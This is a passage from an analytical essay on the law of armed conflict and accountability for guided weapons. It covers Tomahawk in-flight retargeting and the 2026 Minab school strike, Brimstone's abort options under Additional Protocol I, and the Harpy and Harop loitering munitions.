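A third possibility is to have the missile circle until it receives orders. Block IV can fly about 1,600 kilometres at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, which gives it a little under two hours in the air. If the target area is 600 kilometres from the ship, the missile could in principle circle there for about an hour before it had to strike something or crash. Its planners still have to decide before launch what it will do if no message arrives.

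Under American doctrine, the power to choose a target belongs to a commander, who may delegate it to a subordinate. Diverting a missile to a new target requires approval from someone who holds that power, which the sailor who sends the message normally does not. The navy has published much less about how this works for a Tomahawk already in the air, such as how far down the chain of command approval may be delegated or whether a lawyer must see the new target first.

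The United States has fired Tomahawks at Libya, Syria, Yemen and Iran since Block IV entered service, but there seems to be no well-documented public case of a controller redirecting one to a new target during an attack. The clearest demonstrations are tests, such as one in January 2015 in which a Tomahawk from the destroyer USS *Kidd* changed course towards a moving ship after receiving position updates from an aircraft. Most targets on the first night of a war are buildings, so commanders have little reason to use the missile's data link unless they learn something new about a building.

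### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and had begun phoning parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). One father collected his ten-year-old son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The monitoring group Airwars has since named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more.

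The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base and still shared a block with it. Satellite pictures examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the school were removed, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. It also had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils (Reuters, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

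The weapon was almost certainly a Tomahawk. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of one hitting the base next to the school, and Iranian state media showed fragments that Bellingcat and others identified as parts of a Tomahawk, according to ProPublica. The video does not show the school being hit, and the fragments were shown by a party to the war. But the United States is the only party known to have Tomahawks, and The New York Times reported on 11 March that the American military's preliminary investigation had reached the same conclusion, four days after President Trump said Iran was responsible.

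According to officials who described that investigation, the missile went where its users sent it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the armed forces develop targets, had passed on a "target coding" that marked the school as a military building. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, created the coordinates from this outdated information. They were supposed to check the information, and intelligence officers are expected to compare old agency data with recent imagery. The officials could not yet explain why nobody had done so.

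Later reports partly explain the mistake and make it look less innocent. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had become a school and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times without anyone updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late.

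The software repeatedly warned users to recheck outdated intelligence, according to CNN reporting cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two sources say that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the opening of the war. These accounts are anonymous, but they fit the preliminary finding. If they are right, the commanders knew they were relying on information that needed checking, although they did not know that the building was a school.

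Early suspicion fell on artificial intelligence. Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for planning strikes, and The Decoder reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same view from interviews with former officers. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI caused the error is too narrow, because such systems can amplify existing failures. This is a fair point about the campaign's pace, since adding a thousand targets to a list in a day leaves less time to check each one, whoever made the original mistake.

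### What the Pentagon did about it

Central Command finished an initial review on 6 March and ordered a full investigation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hegseth vows thorough probe of school strike that Trump blamed on Iran*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assigned the investigation to a general from outside the command, which Al-Monitor (2026) describes as a usual way to make investigators more independent. The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command kept them for further review. In May, its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end".

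In July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a repeat. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's reply that the investigation was "ongoing". *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

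The military also skipped the last of the three stages in which analysts normally assess a notable strike. In the first two, they determine whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did. Those stages were complete within a week and pointed to American responsibility. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with people involved. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Even so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used the information in those interviews.

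A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base next door. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the American finding, because if the school's own coordinates were in the target file, the United States meant to hit that building, whatever its officers thought was inside. NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission's report isn't binding but could later serve as evidence in international courts.

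### Whether the link could have helped

The missile probably had a data link, because the navy had been replacing its older Tomahawks with Block IV missiles for two decades. If it was a Block IV, a controller could have redirected it in flight to another target or away from people.

This would have made no difference for the first missile, because no one who could have sent the message had a reason to. In Libya in 2011, the British called off their attack when they received news of civilians. At Minab, the equivalent news was seven years old and was in a tool that the people building the target list did not use. There was also much more time to act on it before launch than after. Albergotti describes a review of planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in addition to the years the target was on a list. The flight can have lasted two hours at most.

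The missile's camera might have revealed the mistake by showing a painted sports field. But the same field was visible in satellite pictures, and a controller looking at one frame from a fast missile, with a file open that listed the target as military, would have been less likely to notice it than an analyst with a day to study those pictures. Storm Shadow's image matching would not have helped either. The building still stood where the file placed it, and its blue and pink paint would have made little difference to its outline, so an infrared match would probably have confirmed the target.

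The case for the link is stronger if several missiles arrived one after another. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes three hits. By its account, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents after the first hit, and the second hit that room. The Associated Press could not establish how many munitions struck the school, and it places the calls to parents before the explosions, so the sequence remains uncertain. If Just Security's account is correct, children were still alive inside after the first hit, and someone with a working link could have diverted the later missiles.

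But the people who knew this were in Minab, on landline telephones. The American military knew it had struck the area but still needed time to confirm that a school was among the buildings. Commanders would have had to plan to use the interval, for example by making the second missile circle until someone had examined a picture of the first hit. Just Security argues that launching follow-up missiles without a fresh human assessment may itself breach the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. That seems right where the weapon can wait. A fresh assessment would add one more chance to find a mistake, though an analyst who trusted the old label might still have seen only a damaged military building.

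### Who answers for a target file

One advantage of fixing a mission before launch is clearer accountability. If a Storm Shadow hits the building in its mission file and that building turns out to be a school, the people to question are those who put it in the file, those who checked it and the commander who approved it. The pilot released the missile at the planned place and time. An inquiry can rule out a hurried choice by an operator in the last minute or software picking a different building.

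The Minab strike supports this. The missile was probably a type that its users could redirect in flight, but nothing suggests that anyone did. Within two weeks, reporters could name the agency that had supplied the label and the headquarters that had turned it into coordinates. Investigators could also trace the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 to particular people, because the error lay in the target data. The CIA had wrongly placed a Yugoslav arms agency in the building, and the military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others the following year.

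An inquiry can do this only if the file survives, with a record of who entered each item, who reviewed it, which warnings appeared and who overrode them. Someone outside the chain of command that produced the file must also be able to see it. At Minab the records apparently exist, but for months the command whose officers built the target also controlled the findings. A fixed mission makes responsibility easier to trace, but only for people who can see the file. Families in Minab can't see it, and by July the senators who asked still couldn't.

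Even a complete file may lead to many people rather than one. The New York Times reports that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data. The 2019 analyst knew about the school but did not approve the strike, and the commanders who approved it were unaware of the school. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires the same person to have both understanding and responsibility, and it is doubtful on this evidence that anyone involved in the Minab strike met it. Whoever bypassed the warnings comes closest, because dismissing a notice that the data are old is an identifiable choice, much like the drunk driver's choice to start drinking.

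Lawyers disagree about how serious a breach that would be. Human Rights Watch (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security also says this could violate the law of armed conflict, but doubts that it amounts to a war crime under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. It describes a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law as more realistic. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular service member culpably failed to perform a duty they knew or should have known about, but not that they intended to hit a school. Tying the failure to that person would again depend on the file.

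Just Security also points out that a military lawyer who reviewed the target using the same old label would have found nothing wrong, because lawyers check whether the facts they are given justify an attack and rely on others to verify those facts. The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Requiring it for any target with data older than a set age would probably have done more to protect the children of Minab than any change to the missile.

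### When the target changes in flight

A data link allows a second targeting decision after launch, with less time to make it. Planners can check an alternate target loaded before launch as thoroughly as the main one, and the controller then only has to confirm that those checks are still valid. If the controller wants to send new coordinates, someone has to establish what is there, estimate the harm to civilians and get approval while the missile uses up its fuel. A lawyer consulted at that stage may have ten minutes and a single image with which to assess the target.

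The law does not set a lower standard for a target chosen in flight. But it requires only what is feasible, which depends partly on the time available, so a commander in a hurry may claim that fewer checks were enough. That excuse should carry little weight for a cruise missile. Soldiers under fire may have to shoot at once to survive, but a controller with a Tomahawk in the air can usually leave it on its approved mission or, if that target is no longer lawful, send it to an empty area, and does not have to strike a new target just because a missile is available.

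Defenders of redirection can fairly reply that a target chosen late may rest on much better information. An aircraft may have spotted a launcher five minutes ago, whereas a building that an analyst labelled years ago may since have become a school. At Minab the slow process, with its lawyers and target lists, protected nobody. But fresh information can also mislead. Before the Kabul strike of 2021, American drone crews followed the driver of a white car on live video for about eight hours and mistook him, an aid worker, for a terrorist. An air force inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Responsibility had spread across a series of quick judgements, each of which looked defensible by itself.

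The two uses of the link therefore call for different rules. Diverting a missile away from people should need as few approvals as possible, because the law requires an attacker to cancel once it becomes apparent that a target is civilian, and delay can kill. Redirecting it to a new target starts another attack and should require a separate target file. At a minimum, the file should record who proposed the target, what picture or report they relied on, how old it was, who approved the change and when the missile received the message. Operators who don't have time to record these details probably haven't had time to check the target.

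## Brimstone and the duty to call off an attack

Brimstone is a British missile for destroying vehicles. Nobody can stop the original version after launch. In 2008 the Royal Air Force (RAF) introduced a version with added laser guidance, which the crew can steer away from its target for part of the flight. The crew has perhaps 20 seconds to do this, while a controller may have an hour to redirect a Tomahawk. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but lawyers disagree about what this duty demands once a missile that nobody can stop is in the air.

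### How the first version found its targets

Brimstone dates from the Cold War, when NATO expected to have to destroy hundreds of Soviet armoured vehicles an hour. Its designers started from the Hellfire, an American missile that homes in on reflected laser light. Somebody has to keep the laser on the target until impact, and the RAF wanted a missile that a fast jet could fire and then leave. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, the designers therefore replaced the laser seeker with a small radar whose beam is one degree wide. At a kilometre, the beam is about 17 metres across, and rain and smoke have little effect on it.

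Before firing Brimstone, the crew enters the target's position, the points where the radar starts and stops searching, the point where the missile destroys itself, and the attack mode (Mulholland 2006, *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*). The missile flies to the start point and sweeps the ground ahead in strips. Software classifies what the radar detects, and the missile homes in on an object that matches its target profile. If nothing matches before the stop point, the missile flies on to the self-destruct point and blows up.

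The attack modes keep a group of missiles from all hitting the same tank. Against a column, the crew fires three or six, and each one counts along the column to a different vehicle. Against a wider area, the crew can fire up to 12, and each missile uses the target position and the order of release to calculate a separate patch to search. In 2005 trials, the RAF fired 22 missiles and 21 hit. Mulholland's briefing has no figure for how often the radar correctly ignored a vehicle of the wrong kind, which a commander would need to know before using the missile near civilian traffic.

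Neither the operator nor the missile can change this version's mission parameters after launch. As with the Harpy, users choose an area and a target class, and the missile finds the individual target. That seems to make it an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, though it searches for seconds rather than hours. The American think tank CSIS notes that crews can use this mode on targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight, so they may never see what the missile hits.

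### Why the RAF went back to a laser

In Iraq and Afghanistan, the targets were insurgents driving the same pickups as everyone else, rather than Soviet tank columns. The British rules of engagement required a person to watch each attack until impact, but the crew of a radar-guided Brimstone could only watch, not intervene. According to Defense Media Network, a school bus full of children looks much the same on the missile's radar as a pickup full of insurgents. The comparison is probably loose, since a bus is much longer than a pickup, but radar of this kind cannot show who is inside either.

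In June 2008 the head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, confirmed that the service had secured urgent funding for a new Brimstone seeker. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the seeker would add a "man-in-the-loop" function and reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target. The manufacturer, MBDA, added a laser sensor to the nose of more than 300 existing missiles and kept the radar. The original missile had cost £370 million to develop and buy, and the dual-mode version cost only about £10 million more to develop. Tornados first carried the new version over Iraq that December.

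To guide the missile by laser, the crew puts a crosshair on a vehicle in the aircraft's camera image and fires an invisible beam at it, pulsed in a set code so that the missile ignores other lasers. The sensor in the missile's nose picks up the reflected light, and the missile steers towards it. MBDA (2018) lists three ways to use the weapon: laser alone for stationary targets that reflect little radar, laser and radar together for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and the old fire-and-forget mode for several targets at once. When the crew uses the laser, a human has picked the specific target, so the missile falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. Whether the missile is an autonomous weapon on a given flight therefore depends on the mode the crew selects in the cockpit.

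The RAF returned to Brimstone's original radar mode when it found targets much like those the missile was designed for. Until September 2011, crews over Afghanistan and Libya had fired Brimstones one at a time, guiding each by laser, according to the government notice *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*. That month, Tornado crews found a large group of armoured vehicles near Sabha and fired about two dozen missiles using radar guidance. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles burning, and officials assumed that the missiles had hit others too.

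The Ministry of Defence made the same distinction in its 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It named Brimstone as a source of data for autonomous attacks on easily distinguished targets in uncluttered places, but expected this experience to help little in cities and along coasts. Article 36 objected that the note gave no guidance on how to set the target indicators, or the area and duration of the search, so that a human stays in control. The objection still applies, because the Sabha strike was an easy case and the note does not explain how to recognise a harder one. Britain has since sent Brimstones to Ukraine. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute says that the first version can find and destroy vehicles within a grid that its operators assign.

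### Steering a missile away

If a civilian comes into view after launch, the crew can move the laser spot from the target to empty ground, and the missile follows it. Drone crews call this "shifting cold". Switching the laser off is worse, because a missile that has lost the reflection may continue on roughly the same course and still land close to the target. If the missile is also using its radar, moving the spot helps only if the software gives the laser priority. In fire-and-forget mode, the crew can't divert the missile this way because there is no laser spot for it to follow.

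A crew that expects to do this has to choose empty ground before firing, somewhere the missile can reach and the laser can shine on. Somebody also has to watch the surroundings. On a Reaper, the armed drone that the RAF flies by satellite link, the sensor operator is busy holding the crosshair on the target, so the warning may have to come from the pilot or the third crew member, who handles intelligence.

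Well-documented cases of a crew saving civilians in this way are hard to find. Such rescues may still be common, since a missile that lands in an empty field leaves no death to investigate. The limited public evidence comes mostly from strikes that went wrong. BBC's *Syria war* (2018) reports that a Tornado fired a Brimstone at a suspected lorry bomb in Mosul in January 2017 and set off a large second explosion. A source in the coalition fighting Islamic State believed that the strike had "almost certainly" killed two civilians. If so, the lorry's own explosives may have killed them, and the crew could have prevented the deaths only if they had seen the people and realised how far the blast would reach.

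### The motorcyclist, 26 March 2018

The closest case to a failed abort involved a Hellfire, not a Brimstone. On 26 March 2018 an RAF Reaper followed a vehicle in eastern Syria and fired at it. The ministry's weekly update reported that the missile had destroyed the vehicle and killed the people in it. Five weeks later the defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, told Parliament that the strike had also killed a civilian. Hansard's *Written Statements* (2018) records the explanation that the target was three Islamic State fighters and that a civilian motorbike "crossed into the strike area at the last moment".

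Williamson did not say how many seconds were left or whether the crew tried to steer the missile away. Airwars classes the case as one in which the civilian entered the area just before or just after the release of the weapon. If the motorbike arrived before release, the crew should perhaps not have fired. If it arrived afterwards, their responsibility depends on whether they still had time to move the laser. Wilmot writes in *Benefit of the Doubt* that it was too late for the operator to reverse course, which may well be true but goes further than the official statement.

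There is even some doubt about what happened. In *Airwars investigation with The Guardian reveals major flaws in the Ministry of Defence's narrative*, Dyke and Graham-Harrison found that the strike was missing from the coalition's list of civilian casualties and from a British list of attacks that killed militants. Six Syrian organisations that record deaths had no matching death, although fighting in the area had died down, which would have made one easier to notice. The ministry said it stood by its data. The only civilian death Britain has admitted in its air war against Islamic State is therefore poor evidence of how late a crew can abort.

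### How late is too late

An invented example shows what "the last moment" might mean. Suppose a missile flies for 20 seconds, covering about nine kilometres at Brimstone's speed of roughly 450 metres a second. The crew needs 4 seconds to recognise a civilian and decide to abort, the satellite link takes 1.5 seconds, and the missile needs 3 seconds to get clear of the target. Together these take 8.5 seconds, so the crew can save a civilian only if that person appears in the first 11.5 seconds of the flight.

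| Illustrative case, 20-second flight | Recognise and decide | Link | Steer clear | Beyond rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone crew working by satellite | 4 s | 1.5 s | 3 s | Last 8.5 s |
| Same crew, with an abort rule agreed before firing | 2 s | 1.5 s | 3 s | Last 6.5 s |
| Crew in the aircraft itself | 4 s | none | 3 s | Last 7 s |
| Fire-and-forget missile | no use | none | no use | All 20 s |

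The 3 seconds for steering are needed because the missile must turn more sharply the later it is diverted. To land 100 metres to one side of where it was heading, a missile with 3 seconds left must accelerate sideways at about 22 metres per second squared, a little over twice the acceleration of gravity. With 2 seconds left it needs about five times gravity, and with 1 second left about twenty times. A faster decision can therefore save lives, but there is always a point after which the missile cannot turn sharply enough, even if the decision is instant.

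The same numbers show how much ground a crew has to watch. A motorbike at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in 8.5 seconds. Before the last chance to abort passes, the crew has to be sure that no motorbike within 140 metres of the danger area is heading towards it. A camera zoomed in on the target vehicle may not show that much ground. With a fire-and-forget missile, the crew would have to be sure of this at launch, and the distance would be about 330 metres. For the twelve-minute flight of a Storm Shadow, it would be 12 kilometres, which nobody could keep clear.

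### What Article 57(2)(b) requires

The duty to call off an attack is in Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty as customary law, which binds every state.

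A civilian in the danger area does not by himself make an attack unlawful, because the law forbids only excessive harm to civilians. A crew might lawfully have continued the strike on three fighters even after seeing the motorbike. But the attacker must also take all feasible precautions to minimise harm to civilians. If the crew could follow the vehicle for another five minutes and fire again on an empty stretch of road, they would presumably have to do so.

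The duty to call off an attack also applies only once it has "become apparent" to somebody that the attack is unlawful, so the crew can easily avoid the duty by not looking. To close this gap, the ICRC argues that attackers must keep gathering information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The duty to verify targets before an attack supports this argument.

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. A crew does not have to fly into heavy anti-aircraft fire to get a better view of a road. But inconvenience alone does not make a precaution infeasible, because humanitarian considerations count too. The definition does not specify how much risk a pilot must accept to spare a civilian, and armies and humanitarian organisations tend to disagree about it.

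### Does the duty lapse when nobody can stop the weapon?

When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. This limit is sensible, because soldiers would lose respect for a law that required the impossible.

The treaty's wording gives the other side some support. The neighbouring duties, to verify the target and to choose suitable weapons, apply only as far as is "feasible", but Article 57(2)(b) does not contain that word. The drafters evidently could have limited this duty in the same way and did not. This is only a weak argument, though, because the customary rule, as the ICRC states it, does require only what is feasible.

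A better argument against the British answer is that if the duty to call off an attack disappears whenever the weapon has no abort, an attacker can escape the duty by buying missiles without one. The ICRC holds that instructions given before an attack are never sufficient precautions by themselves, because the duty to cancel continues afterwards. It also denies that a technical feature such as automatic self-deactivation satisfies the duty to take precautions. By that standard, Brimstone's self-destruct point is an advantage but does not replace a commander's judgement about who might be on the road.

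Much of the disagreement disappears if one distinguishes the missile from the attack. The duty to cancel cannot apply to a missile that nobody can stop, but the attack may still be going on. A Tornado crew that has fired three of its 12 missiles at a column and then sees a bus among the vehicles can hold back the other nine, and must do so if firing them would be unlawful. Any breach involving the three already in the air would lie in the decision to fire them, just as a drunk driver's fault lies in the decision to drink.

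### Must an attacker choose the weapon it can stop?

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and methods, with a view to avoiding or at least minimising harm to civilians. The ICRC infers from this rule that an attacker may have to choose a weapon that lets a human intervene, even when all the available weapons are autonomous. The dual-mode Brimstone is an especially clear test of this inference, because the stoppable and unstoppable weapons are the same missile with the same warhead, and the crew chooses between them in the cockpit. If the laser would work and the aircraft can safely stay, the crew has little reason not to use it.

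But being able to call off an attack often has drawbacks. Cloud or smoke can block the laser, and the aircraft has to stay where the crew can point the beam, perhaps within range of enemy guns. One crew can guide only one missile at a time, so with laser guidance the vehicles at Sabha, whose crews had reportedly been shelling civilians, would have had time to scatter. Supplies can also run out. At one point in the Libyan campaign, the RAF had fewer than ten usable dual-mode missiles left. A laser-guided bomb can be stopped, but with a warhead of a couple of hundred kilograms it may endanger more people than a Brimstone that nobody can stop, whose warhead weighs about six kilograms.

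The ICRC says only that the rules "may require" choosing a weapon that can be stopped. Whether they do depends on how much harm the ability to intervene would prevent. Many military lawyers would also argue that the law has never imposed a general duty to use precision weapons, even on states that own them, and that a duty to use stoppable ones would go even further. This is a good argument against a blanket rule, which the ICRC is not proposing.

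That amount varies widely between places. Suppose a civilian passes the target on a road once every five minutes on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that one arrives during a 20-second flight is about 6 in 100. If the crew can abort until 8.5 seconds before impact and spots everyone who arrives before then, the chance of hitting somebody falls to about 3 in 100. On a desert track where one civilian passes each day, the risk is only about 2 in 10,000 even without the abort option, so having it makes almost no difference. A crew attacking on the busier road ought to use the laser unless there is a serious military reason not to, but on the track the speed of a salvo or the safety of the aircraft could easily outweigh the small benefit of being able to abort.

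Even this version of the duty applies only to those who can choose a weapon that can be stopped after launch, so a state that never buys one can say that none was available. Existing law requires states to review the legality of the weapons they adopt, but not to adopt the most controllable ones. The deactivation clause in the Geneva negotiators' September 2026 text addresses part of this problem.

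### Blame for not aborting

After the crew of a fire-and-forget missile has launched it lawfully, nobody can fairly blame them for what happens during the flight. An abort option means that someone has to watch the flight, and that person can be at fault for looking away, hesitating or misjudging what was on the screen. In principle this improves accountability, because one identifiable person has both the power and the duty to prevent a death.

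It can also leave that person unfairly blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame falls on the human nearest to an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in Elish's version the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control back to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that height. The public put much of the blame on the pilots, and much less on a design that had left them out of practice and then required them to take over immediately.

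An operator with an abort button could end up in the same position. In the example above, the button has no effect in the last 8.5 seconds, yet a video of the strike would show a motorbike in plain view throughout that time and an operator apparently doing nothing. Someone who watches the video knowing how it ends will spot the motorbike sooner than the operator did. An inquiry that ignores the time needed to decide, transmit and steer would convict operators for not calling off attacks they could not have stopped in time.

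Operators should still be judged, but this is a reason to judge them carefully. A fair inquiry would compare when the civilian first became visible on the operator's screen with the last moment an abort could have worked. It would also establish whether there was safe ground to steer towards and whether the operator could abort without asking permission. If the civilian was visible in good time and the operator had everything needed to act, blame is appropriate. If the camera's field of view was too narrow or one person had to do the work of two, the responsibility belongs mostly to the commanders who accepted that arrangement. The delay in the link was also someone's decision, made years before the attack.

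None of this is possible without timings, and the British government has refused to release even the location of the March 2018 strike. Airwars took the ministry to a tribunal to get its assessment of the death. Wilmot reports that at the hearing in November 2023, the ministry's witness did not know what standard of proof the military uses to decide whether it has killed a civilian. The ministry won, but the judges criticised the lack of any published procedure, according to Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm 'risks undermining public confidence'*. Airwars also reports that an independent study for the ministry, completed in November 2025, found that Britain has no unified policy on civilian harm.

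The American military has shown that more openness is possible. Dyke and Graham-Harrison point out that, after a freedom of information request from The New York Times, it released some 1,300 documents on its own strikes, many with detailed accounts that included chat logs between drone pilots. Comparable records from 26 March 2018 would probably settle whether the crew had 2 seconds or 12, and could either clear the crew or show that they were at fault.

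## Harpy and Harop: a class of targets fixed at launch, or an operator who watches

The original Brimstone spends a few seconds searching for its target. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can search for up to nine hours, and much can change on the ground in that time. Its maker, the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), also sells Harop, which can stay in the air about as long but sends pictures to an operator, who can choose the target and call off the attack. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with a weapon like Harpy begins, and the answer determines how much its users have to know before they launch it.

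### How Harpy finds a radar

Israel developed Harpy to attack air defences. In the 1982 Lebanon war, Israel had successfully used decoy drones and missiles that home in on radar signals, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). But such missiles fly for only a few minutes, so a radar crew that expects one can switch off the radar and wait. Harpy can keep flying until the crew switches the radar back on, which the crew must eventually do because air defences can do little against aircraft without it.

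Before launch, planners load Harpy with a route, a search area and a library of radar signals. Radars differ in frequency and in the length and spacing of their pulses, which usually makes it possible to tell an air-defence radar from, say, a weather radar. Harpy launches from a canister on a truck or ship, flies to the area and circles there while its software compares each signal it picks up with the library. When a signal matches closely enough, the weapon dives onto the source and explodes. The people who launch it don't need to know in advance where any radar is, which IAI advertises as an advantage.

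Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact. A very similar Taiwanese weapon, the Chien Hsiang, reportedly goes back to circling in case the radar comes on again (Watts and Bode, 2023, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*). Planners can also set priorities. If Harpy NG, a newer version, cannot find its main target, it can attack a secondary one or ditch in a place chosen beforehand.

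The weapon is preset to break off its attack when the radar goes silent because it then has nothing to steer by, and a silent radar already gives the attacker much of what it wanted. This abort condition is not meant to protect civilians. The radar's crew can save themselves by turning the radar off, but people in the house next door have no way to call off the attack, and a seeker that picks up only radar signals cannot detect them.

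IAI's current brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent" and describes it as fire-and-forget. That may not be true of every Harpy in service, since Watts and Bode record that IAI at some point developed a data link that let an operator designate targets. They list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users, but it is unclear which of them have the link.

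The United States, Britain and Germany also worked on loitering weapons that would attack without an operator, but abandoned them during development. Cost and technical problems were part of the reason, but SIPRI also reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. In 2017 SIPRI knew of only four operational loitering weapons that could find and attack targets entirely on their own after launch, all of them Israeli.

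### What the operator of a Harop can do

Harop carries a day-and-night camera in place of the radar seeker, or perhaps alongside it. It flies to a designated area and searches for targets such as tanks, command posts, supply depots and air-defence systems. A satellite link lets the operator select a target at any time during the search, according to FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*. The operator, in a control shelter on the ground, picks the target from the camera image and chooses when to attack. The weapon then dives at a steep or shallow angle with a warhead of about 23 kilograms.

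SIPRI reports that the operator can abort an attack until a few seconds before impact, and may then order the weapon to destroy itself, resume circling or, with some models, fly home. The attacker therefore need not lose the weapon by aborting. An operator who can try again in ten minutes has less reason to press on with a doubtful attack than a Brimstone crew whose missile will hit something either way.

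The operator's control depends on the link to the weapon. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) claims that the weapon is immune to jamming of satellite navigation, but makes no such claim about the link. There is no public information on what a Harop does if the link fails during an attack.

It is also uncertain whether Harop always needs an operator. SIPRI counts it among the four weapons with a fully autonomous mode, though apparently only for attacks on air defences, and Airforce Technology lists an anti-radar homing system among its sensors. In its 2025 brochure, IAI mentions only the camera and promises a human in the loop for the attack. If both descriptions are accurate for some version, its users can choose to have it attack without an operator, as Harpy does. The smaller Mini Harpy combines the two designs, and IAI offers it with operator control or full autonomy "as an option".

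Such options make it hard for outsiders to know how much control people have. According to a post on the ICRC's blog (2023), some loitering munitions seem to have a latent ability to attack based on sensor data alone, and people under stress may accept a system's suggestions uncritically. An operator who confirms whatever the software highlights has little effect on what is attacked.

### What is known of their use in war

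IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" for Harpy, but its brochure names no war, date or target. SIPRI, citing an Azerbaijani defence website, reports that Azerbaijan's forces used Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 and hit six targets, including artillery, air defences, a military runway and a bus full of volunteers. SIPRI adds that the operators reportedly used the human-in-the-loop mode. Azerbaijan used Harop again in the 2020 war, and the blog Hive Security relays press reports that India used it in its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025.

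Harpy could not have attacked the bus, because a bus does not emit radar signals. A bus is a civilian object except while it serves a military purpose, and somebody had to conclude from a camera image, and whatever intelligence they had, that this one was carrying fighters. That conclusion may well have been correct if the volunteers were on their way to join the fighting, but a bus full of commuters looks the same from the air. An operator makes it possible to attack such targets lawfully and can prevent some mistakes. But Harop can also strike many objects that a radar-seeking weapon never would, which gives its users more opportunities to make mistakes.

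### Why the ICRC puts the attack at activation

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to verify targets as far as feasible. With a Storm Shadow, planners can do this before launch because they know which building they mean to hit. The crew launching a Harpy has no particular radar in mind, so it has no specific target to verify before launch.

The ICRC nevertheless puts the whole judgement before launch, because it considers an attack to begin when the weapon is activated. It argues that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that activation is their last chance to do so if the weapon needs no further human input. It also cites as a precedent the 1996 protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply as soon as someone lays a mine.

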